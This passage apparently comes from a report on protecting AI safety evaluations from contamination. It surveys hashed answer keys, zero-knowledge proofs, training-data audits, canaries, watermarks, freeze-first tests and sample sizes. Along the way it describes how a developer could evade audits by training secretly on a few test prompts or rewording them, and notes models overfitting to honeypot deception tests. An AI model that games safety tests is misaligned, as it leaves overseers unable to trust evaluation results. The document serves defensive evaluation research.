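Even this is cheap for a small safety test. If the 200 prompts and their answers averaged 500 tokens each, the whole test would cost $5.80 and take about 15 hours, compared with 12 cents and 8 minutes on the GPU. The obstacle is that a frontier model wouldn't fit. Schnabl and colleagues expected GPU enclaves to reduce the overhead to about five times, and the later measurements suggest it is lower still.

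Multi-party computation is harder to use for a safety test. In the Llama 2 test, the model only had to supply the missing last word of a passage. At 12.27 seconds each, 200 such items would take about 41 minutes, and the two computers would exchange nearly 8 terabytes of data. If every further word took as long, 200 answers of 300 words would take more than eight days, and the model tested is far smaller than the ones that matter most.

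### Publishing the questions and hiding the answers

Some tests can make their questions public and keep only the answers secret, so nobody needs an enclave or a custodian to run them. Bricman (2023) proposed this in *Hashmarks* for dangerous subjects such as biological weapons, where an ordinary answer key would help terrorists.

In Bricman's scheme, several experts write questions and hash the correct answers. They then answer one another's questions and hash those answers too. An auditor keeps the questions on which enough hashes agree, without reading any answers, and publishes them with their hashes. A developer can hash a model's answer and check whether it matches the published hash. Each hash combines the answer with its question, so an attacker can't reuse one list of precomputed hashes for every question.

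As with any hash of a short answer, the weakness is that an attacker can guess the answer, and a yes-or-no answer takes at most two tries. Bricman recommends a hash function slow enough that one core of an ordinary processor computes about one hash a minute. Trying a list of 1,000 chemical names would then take about 17 hours on one core, or about a minute on 1,000 cores. An attacker with a language model can speed this up by trying the model's most likely answers first. If the right answer is among the top hundred, one core will find it in under two hours. Bricman acknowledges this problem and suggests using obscure questions, each with one unambiguous answer.

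The lab's test for deception has nothing like that, because people can word an honest answer in many ways. Bricman also notes that the scheme can't stop a model from hiding what it knows.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so it gives an attacker nothing to test guesses against except the question itself. For example, suppose the question is to find a number x such that 5ˣ leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23. The answer is 6, and a person who knows it can prove that they know it without revealing it.

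1. The prover picks a secret random number, such as 3, and sends the remainder of 5³, which is 10.
2. The checker picks a random challenge, such as 4.
3. The prover multiplies the challenge by the answer and adds the secret number: 3 + (4 × 6) = 27. Powers of 5 repeat every 22 steps here, so the prover sends 27 − 22 = 5.
4. The checker works out two remainders. The first is that of 5⁵, which is 20. The second is that of 10 × 8⁴, which is also 20. They match, so the checker accepts.

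The random 3 disguises the 6, so the reply doesn't reveal the answer. A prover who didn't know the answer could prepare for one particular challenge, but would probably fail on a challenge chosen at random. With numbers this small, anyone could find x by trial and error, and a cheat would sometimes pass by luck, so real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

*P4Bench*, which Zhao, Zhang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses a more general kind of zero-knowledge proof. The researchers publish discrete logarithm problems, which are the type described above, and Boolean satisfiability problems, in which the solver must find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. Developers run their models on the problems and submit proofs that the answers are correct. Anyone can check the proofs, but the answers stay secret, so a future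 model can't pick them up from the internet. Zhao and colleagues report that the proofs are practical to make and check, and that the test separates stronger frontier models from weaker ones.

This removes the need to trust an organiser's grading. But a correct answer doesn't show where it came from. A developer could find one with specialised software and credit it to the model, or work on the published problems for as long as it liked before submitting anything. Both types of problem have answers that a short program can check, but no such program can tell whether a model has been honest. Safety test questions also usually have to stay secret.

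Zero-knowledge proofs can also cover the model's own calculations. *NanoZK* (2026) describes how a company could prove that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model's weights. The method proves each layer separately and links the proofs with commitments. For a lab's customers, this could one day serve the same purpose as attestation without requiring trust in a chip maker. So far, the measured proofs cover pieces much smaller than a layer of GPT-2, and the speeds for a model of GPT-2's size are only projections. The method also would not keep the nonprofit's prompts from the lab, because the company that runs the model still reads every prompt.

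## The case for checking what the model was trained on

Records, custodians and enclaves all protect the test set. An outsider could instead check the text the model was trained on, which is finite and which the developer normally has a copy of. If that text contains neither the lab's 200 prompts nor anything close to them, the model can't have learnt them from it, no matter who has read them.

Checking what the model was trained on works even for tests that are already public, which no custodian can make secret again. It also catches accidental training on the test that the developer doesn't know about and so can't report. An outsider can search the training data, if the developer shares it, or examine the finished model for signs that it was trained on the test.

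### The GPQA questions in an open training set

Soofi S is an open German and English language model from a consortium that the German government funds. In July 2026 its developers disclosed that outsiders had found test questions in its training data. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team had published a dataset called QA-base, which was supposed to contain reworded training questions from 25 standard benchmarks. Shortly after the release, people looking through it noticed reworded questions from GPQA, a very hard science test, in English and in machine-translated German.

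Benchmarks often come in separately labelled parts, and the team's software selected parts by label. GPQA has only one part, the test itself, which the hosting site labels "train" by default, so the software treated it as training data. The team then checked the rest of QA-base and found the same kind of mistake with three other benchmarks. One of these, TruthfulQA, is fairly close to a safety test because it measures whether a model repeats popular falsehoods.

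The developers had seen no warning in the model's scores. During the last main phase of training, its score on the hardest GPQA questions rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4, with no jump when the leaked questions came in. Some other scores rose as much or more, and one programming score rose by 18.3 points. QA-base made up only about 0.05% of the data for that phase. Some of the 11-point rise on GPQA may have been genuine, but it is hard to know how much without a second model trained on clean data. The team had counted GPQA among its held-out tests in the first version of its report, presumably in good faith.

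Droste and colleagues removed GPQA from their results, recalculated the averages for every model they compared, withdrew the held-out results and released a corrected dataset. Their software now checks each benchmark against a list based on its original publication, which addresses the actual mistake. It also screens training data for runs of words that match a test, but this might well have missed many of the reworded questions, since standard filters caught few of the training examples in Olmo 3's data that were equivalent to test problems.

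This case is a good argument for publishing training data. The developers had the data all along and missed the problem, while outsiders found it soon after they could examine the data. But few developers of frontier models publish their data, and even the Soofi team couldn't publish all of theirs, because about 1.3% of the mixture for the first phase came from a licensed archive of newspapers and trade journals.

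Searching only for the test items can also be too narrow. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, traced patient and hospital codes through public collections of tissue images that developers use for both training and testing. One training collection included every patient in one widely used test and 92% of the patients in another. The makers of a different training set had properly separated its patients from those in its test, but every test patient came from a hospital that had also supplied training images. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, so a model can learn to recognize those differences instead of the disease. Similarly, a search for the lab's 200 prompts would miss training dialogues by the contractor who wrote the prompts.

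### Proving which data produced a model

If the training data is private, a developer could train a model on one dataset and show an auditor a different, clean one. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls the solution "proof-of-training-data", a procedure that convinces an auditor that particular data produced a particular model.

1. *Fix the order.* The developer hashes every training document, joins the hashes and a random number r, and hashes the result to get a seed: s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ r). A public program turns the seed into the model's starting weights and the order in which it will see the documents.
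2. *Train and save.* The developer trains the model and saves a copy, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals.
3. *Hand over.* The auditor receives the data, the code, the settings and all the checkpoints, and confirms that the seed matches.
4. *Look for omissions.* The auditor checks whether the model really trained on the documents that the developer listed.
5. *Look for additions.* The auditor checks for unusual changes between checkpoints, and repeats some stretches of training to see whether they lead to the same weights.

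The seed makes it hard to invent a dataset afterwards. Changing one letter of one document changes the seed and therefore the whole order of training, so the checkpoints would no longer match that order.

Step 4 works because a model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on. Choi and colleagues measure this for a document d and a checkpoint W as

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen documents − loss on d,

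where loss is a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. M should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trains on d. If the developer secretly skipped many of the listed documents, too few of them will show the jump. The auditor needs to check only about 1% of the documents.

Additions are harder to detect, because an auditor can't measure M for a document it has never seen. But extra data tends to move the weights further between checkpoints, so the auditor can use the size of that movement to choose which stretches to repeat. Choi and colleagues tested this on a small version of GPT-2, with a checkpoint about every 490 million tokens. They secretly added either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% more text of a different kind to one stretch, and repeating the stretch revealed the addition in both cases.

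The new checks take an estimated 1.3% as much computing as the original training. Repeating stretches of training takes additional computing and requires hardware that can reproduce them. The auditor also sees the developer's data, weights and code, so the developer has to trust it with very valuable secrets. The method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its own outputs, because that data doesn't exist in advance. This is a serious gap for safety claims, since labs use reinforcement learning heavily to shape their models' behavior.

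The small size of a safety test is an even bigger problem. At 500 tokens each, the lab's 200 prompts and their answers total 100,000 tokens. The smallest addition in the GPT-2 experiment was about 25 million tokens, or 250 times as much. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect small additions and describe it as a set of heuristics that nobody has proved secure. The method could give an auditor reasonable confidence that the declared data is most of what the model trained on. A search of that data can find prompts that got in by accident, but a developer who deliberately trained on them without declaring them would probably go undetected.

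### Searching secret data for a secret test

If the lab won't publish its training data and the nonprofit won't show the lab its 200 prompts, they can still check whether the prompts appear in the data. Choi and colleagues suggest that a developer could give the auditor hashes of its data and weights, and supply the full files only on a secure computer cluster that both sides trust. The nonprofit could load its prompts onto the same cluster, and the software could output only the number of matches.

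Without a shared cluster, the two sides could use a Merkle tree of documents with sorted entries. An ordinary Merkle tree can show that a document is in a collection, and sorting the entries makes it possible to show that a document is missing too.

1. The lab hashes every run of thirteen consecutive words in its training data. It sorts the hashes, builds a Merkle tree over the sorted list and publishes the root.
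2. The nonprofit hashes every run of thirteen words in its prompts and sends those hashes to the lab.
3. For each hash, the lab opens either the matching entry or the two neighbouring entries between which the hash would have to fall. Their positions in the tree show that nothing lies between them, so that run of words isn't on the list.

The lab doesn't receive the prompts, and the nonprofit sees only a few hashes of the training data. The main collection behind Soofi S has about 16 trillion tokens before repetition, so its list of hashes would take up at most about 520 terabytes, which is large but manageable.

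The lab could leave documents off the list, so an auditor would still have to rebuild at least part of it from data known to have produced the model. The lab could also hash likely sentences to see whether any match what the nonprofit sent, which is a danger if the prompts follow a template. Private set intersection, a cryptographic method, would prevent this. It finds the entries that two lists share without revealing the others, and can give the result to the nonprofit alone.

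All these hashes match exact words, so they miss reworded prompts. Searching by meaning requires software that can read both the test prompts and the training data, and a secure enclave is a good place to run it.

### Testing whether a model knows the order

Outsiders who can't see the training data can still look for traces of a test in the model. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) does this using the order of the questions. If the people who made a test shuffled the questions before publishing them, a model that never trained on the file should not systematically assign the published order a higher probability than other orders. A model that trained on the file may do so because it has memorised which question follows which.

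Suppose the nonprofit once published an older set of prompts in random order. An outsider asks the lab's model how probable it finds the whole file. The outsider then shuffles the prompts 99 times and asks again each time. The model finds two of the shuffled files more probable than the published one, so

p = (2 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.03.

If the model had never seen the file, the published order would rank this high only 3% of the time.

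With 99 shuffles, p can't fall below 0.01, and getting down to one in a billion this way would take about a billion shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore cut the file into pieces, such as 50, and compare each piece's log-probability in the published order with its average over several shuffles. If the published order wins by 0.8 on average, and the 50 differences have a standard deviation of 2, then

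t = 0.8 / (2 / √50) ≈ 2.8,

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.003. A stronger preference for the published order can produce a far smaller one.

To see how much exposure the test needs, the researchers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text and ten test sets, most with about 1,000 questions.

| Copies of the test in the training data | Number of test sets | p-values |
|---|---|---|
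| 1 | 3 | 0.16 to 0.48 |
| 10 | 3 | all below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 50 or 100 | 4 | too small for the software to tell from zero |

In further experiments, detection became reliable at around four copies. The method missed every test set that the model had seen only once.

Oren and colleagues then tested five public models for contamination on eight benchmarks and found little sign of it. The lowest p-value among their 38 published results was 0.001, for Mistral 7B on a set of school science questions. A value that low would turn up by chance about 4% of the time in 38 independent tests of clean models, so they were right to treat it cautiously.

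The method needs no access to weights or training data, but the outsider must be able to get the model's probabilities for any text they choose. Many commercial services return only the model's answers. The test file must also list its questions in random order. The researchers suspected that at least 14 of the 57 subject tests in MMLU, a popular benchmark, were not in random order, and a model never trained on such a test might still prefer its published order. A developer could also train on the questions and still pass easily by shuffling or rewording them first.

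### What three companies' models remembered

An outsider can also prompt a model to find out what it has memorized. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes doing this with models from three companies. Each task in SWE-bench Verified is to fix a real bug in public software, and the original programmer's fix is also public.

OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of these tasks could be passed only by adding an option with a particular name, which the instructions didn't require. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the name and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

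OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 was given the task's ID number, its description, the correct fix and the hidden checks. It had 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorized, and could change its approach after each one. A separate model rated how much new information each reply contained. When the evidence looked strong, a further step made sure that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much itself, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

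All three models reproduced details of some tasks. GPT-5.2 gave the exact fix for one task after seeing a short excerpt of its description. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini, given only a task's ID number, produced details of the description and the whole fix, including line numbers.

These examples are not equally convincing. A good programmer with GPT-5.2's hint might have written much the same two-line fix. Claude quoted a comment that was in the public code until the fix deleted it, so Claude might have known the comment without seeing the fix. Gemini's answer is much harder to explain without exposure to the fix. OpenAI gives no count of the contaminated tasks, so its examples show that contamination happened but not how widespread it was.

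OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro. The same kind of questioning had found fewer and milder cases there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix word for word. But in July, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken.

### Canary strings and watermarks

People who write a test can make leaks detectable by putting a canary string, which is a long random string, in every file. Developers can then keep the test out of their training data by removing any document that contains the string. If a finished model can complete the string from its first half, the string must have been in its training data, because nobody could guess it. OpenAI recommends filtering strictly by canary strings and protecting published tests with a password.

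A canary string is easy to add but also easy to lose. Someone who copies the questions into a blog post may leave out the string, and then the filter won't detect them. People also quote canary strings when they discuss contamination, so a model that can reproduce the string wasn't necessarily trained on the questions.

A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the wording. Suppose the nonprofit writes two versions of each of its 200 prompts, with the same meaning but different phrasing. It flips a coin to decide which one to use and locks the other away. Later it checks which version of each prompt a new model finds more probable. A model that has seen neither version should prefer the used one about 100 times out of 200, with a standard deviation of

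√(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7.

The chance that a clean model would favor the used version at least 120 times is only about 0.3%. The coin flips make this calculation valid regardless of any stylistic bias in the model. For another kind of watermark, a language model rewords the questions with a slight, secret bias toward certain words. The nonprofit then checks the suspected model for the same bias.

A watermark could help a custodian that must send its prompts to the lab's servers under a no-logging agreement. If the lab's next model assigns clearly higher probability to the versions the custodian sent than to the versions it kept locked away, the lab has probably broken the agreement. Shuffling the file removes any signal from the order of the questions but leaves this watermark intact, and part of the watermark may survive light rewording. But the check requires the model's probabilities and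 exposes the locked-away versions to the lab, so the custodian can use them only once.

### Why a clean result proves little

A positive result from one of these methods can be close to proof. If the prompts are in the training data, anyone with access can read them there. A tiny p-value from a properly shuffled file has hardly any explanation other than training on that file. A negative result is much weaker evidence, because it may mean only that the method wasn't sensitive enough.

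Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model trained on a test set, and a detector catches half of all contaminated models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. If the detector flags the model, the chance of contamination rises to about 96%. If it doesn't, the chance falls only to about 18%. The detector might catch just 10% of cases where the test items were reworded or rarely repeated, and a clean result would then lower the chance from 30% to 28%, which is hardly worth reporting.

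A safety test is likely to be hard to detect in training data. A set of 200 prompts that leaked through one contractor would probably appear once, perhaps reworded, among trillions of words. Developers who report that they checked for contamination should therefore say which method they used and what it would have missed. They could measure what it misses by planting harmless test questions in the training data, in varying numbers of copies, and reporting how many the method found.

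Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, wants every coding leaderboard to publish an audit trail that includes its leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. The second score is a good idea for safety tests too. If a model's failure rate is 6% overall but 11% on prompts not found in the training data, readers should see both figures, though the second will be noisy if the subset is small.

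An auditor with access to the training data can also notice things that a search for copied text would miss. Such a search might have found nothing in the transcripts that Anthropic modelled on its honeypots, but an auditor who read a sample would have seen the resemblance at once.

But even with full access to the training data, an auditor couldn't tell that a researcher had read the 200 prompts and then changed how the training process rewards similar conversations. The prompts would be absent from the data, and the model wouldn't have memorized them. The auditor would have to learn what happened from the access log or the researcher.

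## The case for tests opened only after the method is frozen

Supporters of this approach want developers to freeze a method, allowing no further changes, before anyone writes the test or before the test's answers exist. If a lab finishes its model in May and a nonprofit writes its 200 prompts in June, no employee, contractor or web crawler can have brought those prompts into the model's development.

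If the tests are opened only after the method is frozen, the lab has to show only that the freeze came first, which is much easier than showing that nobody ever consulted the tests. It can publish a hash of the finished model when it freezes, and the nonprofit can record when the prompts were opened. If those dates are accurate, nobody in development read the prompts, trained on them or learned from earlier scores on them. The order also rules out a researcher reading a test and quietly changing what the training process rewards. The lab could still freeze twenty versions and publish the one that happened to score best, so it should name a single version when it freezes.

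*Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (2026), a study of a small language model whose proposals must pass outside checks, froze its method before building the benchmark and applied its decision rule once. This order doesn't rule out bias, because people who build a benchmark for their own method know its weaknesses and may unintentionally avoid testing them.

### Protein structures that nobody has published

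Biologists have tested predictions of protein structures in roughly this way since 1994. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the aim is to predict the shape from the sequence. In the early 1990s the field seemed to be advancing quickly, but the methods did poorly in real use. According to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021), some reported successes may have been "predictions" of structures that the predictors already knew. A group of scientists set up a contest, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), to measure honestly how well the methods worked.

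Every two years, laboratories tell CASP's organisers about structures they have just solved or are about to solve. The organisers publish the sequences, and contestants send in predicted shapes. In the 2026 round, automatic servers have 72 hours for a typical target and other groups have two weeks, according to CASP's *Questions and Answers*. Each team may submit up to five structures. Assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental results. They may not compete in the parts they judge (CASP, 2026), and they see only group numbers in the format Lupas and colleagues describe.

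In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold2 predicted protein structures so accurately that an assessor concluded the group had either nearly solved the problem or "cheated somehow". Lupas and colleagues, who were also assessors, had measurements from a protein whose structure they had failed to work out for almost a decade. They entered it as a target, and AlphaFold2's prediction was good enough to let them solve the structure. This is about as strong as evidence that a test went unread gets, because nobody had the answer to leak.

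For many CASP targets, the structure already exists while the contest is running, so the organisers depend on secrecy. PDBj, the Japanese branch of the public archive of protein structures, tells suppliers to keep their data out of papers, preprints and talks until the predictions are in. *Target highlights in CASP13* reports that the organisers cancelled eight of 75 targets in 2018, either because relevant information came out early or because the structure wasn't ready in time.

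CASP also doesn't require groups to freeze their methods. A group can spend two weeks adapting its software to one sequence, but without the structure it can't tell which changes helped. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories of the 2026 round. Its software ran several prediction programs and chose among their outputs. This selection was harmless because the team could judge the outputs only by its own estimates of their quality.

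Developers can tell from a safety test's prompts what a good answer looks like, so they must not see even the prompts until the method is frozen.

### The LLM Olympiad

*LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) proposes testing language models in a five-stage event based on school olympiads, where contestants know the rules but not the problems.

1. *Tasks.* The organisers invite the public to propose difficult tasks. In the simplest version, people who propose tasks may not enter models in the same round. A committee selects and edits the tasks, screens them for overlap with existing text and looks for loopholes in the scoring.
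2. *Seal.* The committee bundles the tasks with the scoring code, encrypts the bundle and publishes a hash of it. Contestants don't learn even what types of task to expect. They do get a syllabus that covers input and output formats, time limits, permitted tools and scoring policy.
3. *Freeze.* Each contestant commits to one model before seeing any task.
4. *Run.* A single test program runs every entry under the same rules. The organisers decide beforehand how to treat timeouts and models whose answers vary from run to run. If they find a bug, they disclose it, fix it and rerun everyone.
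5. *Release.* The organisers publish the scores, and then the tasks, the scoring code and the test program, so that others can check the results.

Hiding the task types improves on most hidden tests, because a team can do little to prepare for an unknown type of task except make its model better in general.

Cruz and Aji would report results at two levels of assurance. The higher level is for open models, which the organisers run on their own machines. The lower level is for closed models, which the organisers reach through an endpoint on the company's servers. The company commits to a version and agrees not to update it during the test, though Cruz and Aji acknowledge that this promise is not a technical guarantee.

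They also concede that their event would give stronger evidence than a public leaderboard but would not prove that a model had never seen the material, because a "new" task may closely resemble something on the web. Their timetable is another reason for caution. The call for tasks takes four to six weeks, sealing takes four, and the call for models takes another four to six before the freeze. The earliest tasks could therefore be three or four months old when the models stop changing, and the event relies on its committee to keep them secret throughout. Strictly speaking, this is a sealed test with a good freeze rule, not a test written after the freeze. Moving the freeze to the start would fix that, but contestants would have to wait months for a score on a model that might be out of date by then.

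Nobody had run the event when Cruz and Aji proposed it. They suggest a pilot with five to ten tasks of 100 to 500 items each. With so few tasks, a model's rank may depend heavily on which ones the committee picks, so they recommend publishing a score for each task.

### Fresh twins of old tests

A tester can also write a new version of a test that developers have already used, and compare scores on the two. Scale AI did this for GSM8k, a public set of school arithmetic problems from 2021. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes how Scale AI built the new version, GSM1k.

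The annotators looked at three GSM8k problems that took the same number of steps to solve, then wrote new ones that took that many steps, without help from any language model. Other annotators solved each new problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded any problem on which the two answers differed. The team then removed problems until the distribution of answer sizes was similar to GSM8k's, because models struggle with bigger numbers. This left 1,205 of the 2,108 problems.

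The team then checked whether the new problems matched the old ones. Annotators asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones. Two models trained only on text from before GSM8k's release did about equally well on both sets. These checks are sensible, but a comparison based on 14 people solving about four problems from each set could easily miss a modest difference in difficulty.

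In the final version of the paper, models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k. (Cruz and Aji quote 13 points, which comes from an earlier version.) Nearly all Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

Memorisation seems to explain only part of this. Models that assigned higher probability to the GSM8k text tended to have larger gaps, but the correlation was modest. One of the most overfitted models showed little sign of having memorised the problems. Zhang and colleagues suspect that information about the solutions reached it through a second model, which was used to grade its reasoning during training. They also suggest that some developers chose between versions of their models by GSM8k score. A search of the training data would miss that kind of selection and could well miss a leak through a grader, but a fresh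 test can expose the effects of both.

Similar scores on the old and fresh tests don't show that a developer left the old test alone. Zhang and colleagues think the leading models may have been trained on GSM8k but become good enough at arithmetic that this doesn't matter. For most purposes this uncertainty is fine, since the score on the fresh test is the one to rely on.

The same approach has exposed inflated scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods. In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) wrote a new set of questions to match its section on common misconceptions. Of the twenty models they tested, some scored as much as 16 points lower on the new questions, and GPT-4 scored 11 points lower. They accepted the new set only after four tests failed to distinguish it from the original, but those tests could have missed a difference. On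 one older model, the comparison of difficulty had a margin of 8 points either way. A difference in difficulty could plausibly explain some of the smaller gaps, though probably not a gap of 16 points.

*Excess Separability* (2026) points out that imperfect matching between GSM8k and GSM1k could explain the gaps in scores as well as memorisation does. It proposes checking whether a simple classifier can use surface features to tell the two sets apart. If it can, every comparison between them needs a caveat.

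Another test set, GSM-Symbolic, filled templates based on GSM8K problems with new names and numbers, and the paper introducing it reported that all 25 models tested did worse on the new problems. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 open models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. It also found that the new problems contained larger numbers than the originals, although the GSM-Symbolic paper had said otherwise. So researchers have had trouble making a new test as hard as the old one even in primary-school arithmetic, where difficulty ought to be easy to control, and it will be harder to do for deception scenarios.

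### Fresh scenarios for a safety test

The lab claims an improvement, so the new prompts don't have to match the old ones. The nonprofit can run the old and new models on the same fresh prompts. If the prompts are unusually hard, both models will fail more often, and the comparison will still be fair. Only the absolute failure rate is in doubt, since a model that fails on 6% of one set of scenarios might fail on 12% of another.

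The people who write the prompts should know what behaviour to test but not how the lab trained against it. A writer who knows that the lab used thousands of sales dialogues might avoid sales scenarios or write extra ones, and the result would depend partly on the writer's opinion of the lab. The writers also have to start from nothing after the freeze, because reusing an idea from an old draft would make the date on the new file misleading. The nonprofit should settle the scoring rule before anyone sees an answer.

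Rewording existing test scenarios isn't enough. Sonnet 4.5 had an excellent score on Anthropic's honeypot scenarios and would probably have done nearly as well on fresh variants, because the company had trained it on situations of that kind. Close variants can show whether a developer has overfitted to particular items, but testing whether good behaviour carries over requires unfamiliar scenarios, so a careful nonprofit would write some of each.

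### Drawing the prompts from a seed

A program can also generate the prompts, for example by combining different jobs, secrets and pressures. A number called the seed determines every choice, so the same program and seed always produce the same prompts. Nobody can know the prompts before the freeze if the seed is unknowable until then. The two sides could agree on such a seed as follows.

1. The nonprofit finishes the program and publishes a hash of it.
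2. The lab freezes its model and publishes a hash of that.
3. Both sides have already named a future output of a public randomness beacon, such as the first one after noon on 1 June.
4. When the number appears, they use it as the seed. The program produces the prompts, and the test runs straight away.
5. Afterwards the nonprofit releases the program, or shows it to an auditor, who can regenerate the prompts and compare them with the ones it used.

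It matters that they name the output in advance. Otherwise the nonprofit could try several seeds and keep the one whose prompts it preferred.

If the lab and the nonprofit don't trust any beacon, each can choose a secret random number and publish a commitment to it before the freeze. Afterwards they open both commitments and add the numbers. If the lab chose 417 and the nonprofit chose 858, the sum is 1,275, and dropping the thousands gives a seed of 275. (Real numbers would be far longer.) As long as one side chose at random and kept its number secret, the other can't steer the result. However, whichever side opens second can work out the seed first and refuse to continue if it dislikes the prompts, so the rules should treat a refusal as a forfeit. The nonprofit could also leak its number to the lab before the freeze, but adding a beacon's output to the sum would make the leak useless.

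*QEncodeBench* (2026), which tests whether models can translate ordinary problems into a form that a quantum computer can use, shows how researchers can check an older test set against newly generated items. The researchers reserved a range of seeds for their generator and later used them to produce 126 fresh items. Without extended reasoning, the model they tested scored 10.0% on the original set and 9.5% on the fresh one. With extended reasoning, it scored 45.4% and 52.4%. These scores show no sign that the model had an advantage on the original items, but with 126 fresh items, even a seven-point gap could easily be chance. The researchers controlled the reserved seeds themselves, so outsiders have to trust that nobody had used them earlier.

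A seed hides which prompts will appear, but not what kind. If the lab gets the program that generates them, it can produce a million practice prompts and train on them before the freeze. The nonprofit therefore has to keep the program secret until then, which brings back the problem of guarding a file. Asking people to write new scenarios after the freeze is slower but avoids that problem.

### How many fresh prompts a test needs

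Suppose the old model really fails on 10% of prompts and the new one on 6%. The nonprofit wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding a difference that is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If each model gets its own prompts, the number needed for each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.06 × 0.94) / (0.10 − 0.06)² ≈ 720.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With 200 prompts for each model, the chance of detecting this improvement is only about 31%. If the old model failed on 20 of 200 prompts and the new one on 12, the gap wouldn't be significant, since two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 14% of the time. So the lab's 200 prompts would be too few to establish the improvement it announced, even if they had been sealed.

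Giving both models the same prompts helps if they tend to fail on the same ones, because prompts that both pass or both fail add no noise to the comparison.

| Comparison | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| Separate prompts for each model | about 720 each |
| Same prompts, and the old model also fails on two thirds of those the new model fails | about 390 |
| Same prompts, and the old model also fails on all of those the new model fails | about 190 |

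The nonprofit can't know the overlap beforehand, so it should probably plan for something near the top of the table. Rarer failures need far more prompts. Telling a 1% failure rate from a 0.6% rate would require a separate set of about 7,800 prompts for each model.

These figures assume that the prompts are independent. If the nonprofit writes ten variants of each scenario, and results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.2, it needs 1 + (9 × 0.2) = 2.8 times as many prompts, or about 2,000 instead of 720. Variants are easy to generate, but each one adds much less information than a new scenario.

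### Closed models and tests that work once

If the test is newer than the model, it remains to check whether the model stayed the same. For an open model, anyone can do this by comparing hashes of the weights. A closed model could change behind its interface between the freeze and the test, and Cruz and Aji note that this can happen without any intent to cheat. A company may send some requests to a different model or alter its service under heavy load.

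Cruz and Aji suggest repeating a few items during the test to see whether the answers stay consistent. This might catch a model switch partway through, but not one made before the first prompt arrived. Running the whole test within hours of finishing the prompts leaves the company little time to react to them, and attestation from a secure enclave could link the answers to the model that the lab hashed in May.

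Testing a closed model also exposes the prompts to its developer, so each set can serve as an unseen test only once. Zhang and colleagues had to send GSM1k to several companies, and they withheld a few problems in case of a leak. Scale AI's *Math* page marks its GSM1k leaderboard as deprecated from January 2025, less than a year after it launched.

Some benchmarks are meant to keep a fixed test set usable for longer by scoring each model only on items newer than its training data. *SGAnalog* (2026), a test based on public chip designs, records a date for every circuit so that readers can apply this filter, but none of its circuits were newer than Claude Opus 5's training data.

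A safety tester would have to write new prompts for every new model. Only 57% of the problems that annotators wrote for GSM1k made it into the final set. At that rate, a nonprofit that needed 720 good prompts would have to commission about 1,260 each time.

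## Where the views part: what secrecy changes and what it costs

Commissioning more than a thousand prompts for every new model is a lot of work just to keep a test secret. Some researchers doubt that secrecy changes scores much, and others worry that it hides more problems than it prevents.

### Do sealed tests give different scores?

Some of the doubters' evidence comes from *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026). The researchers measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks, drawn mainly from AI companies' reports and widely cited papers. A benchmark is saturated when the best models' scores are so close together, and so near the highest anyone has achieved, that the benchmark can't show which model is better. By their measure, 29 of the 60 were highly saturated, and private benchmarks did no better than public ones. They advise designers not to rely on a hidden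 test set alone to keep a benchmark useful.

But only four of the 60 benchmarks were classified as private. Even if none of those four had been saturated, the same result would occur about 6% of the time with four benchmarks picked at random from the 60. So a count of saturated benchmarks could hardly have revealed even a large benefit from secrecy.

Some of the labels are doubtful too. The sample includes five benchmarks that keep the answers to their official test sets hidden (FrontierMath, GLUE, SuperGLUE, SQuAD and DROP), so Akhtar and colleagues must have counted at least one of them as public. This is defensible, because developers often report scores on the parts of the older benchmarks whose answers are public, but it makes the comparison less clear. An example in the paper's appendix also lists GPQA Diamond as having 564 questions, when it has 198.

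The measure of saturation compares the gap between the first and fifth scores with an estimate of the noise:

S = exp(−(gap / noise)²)

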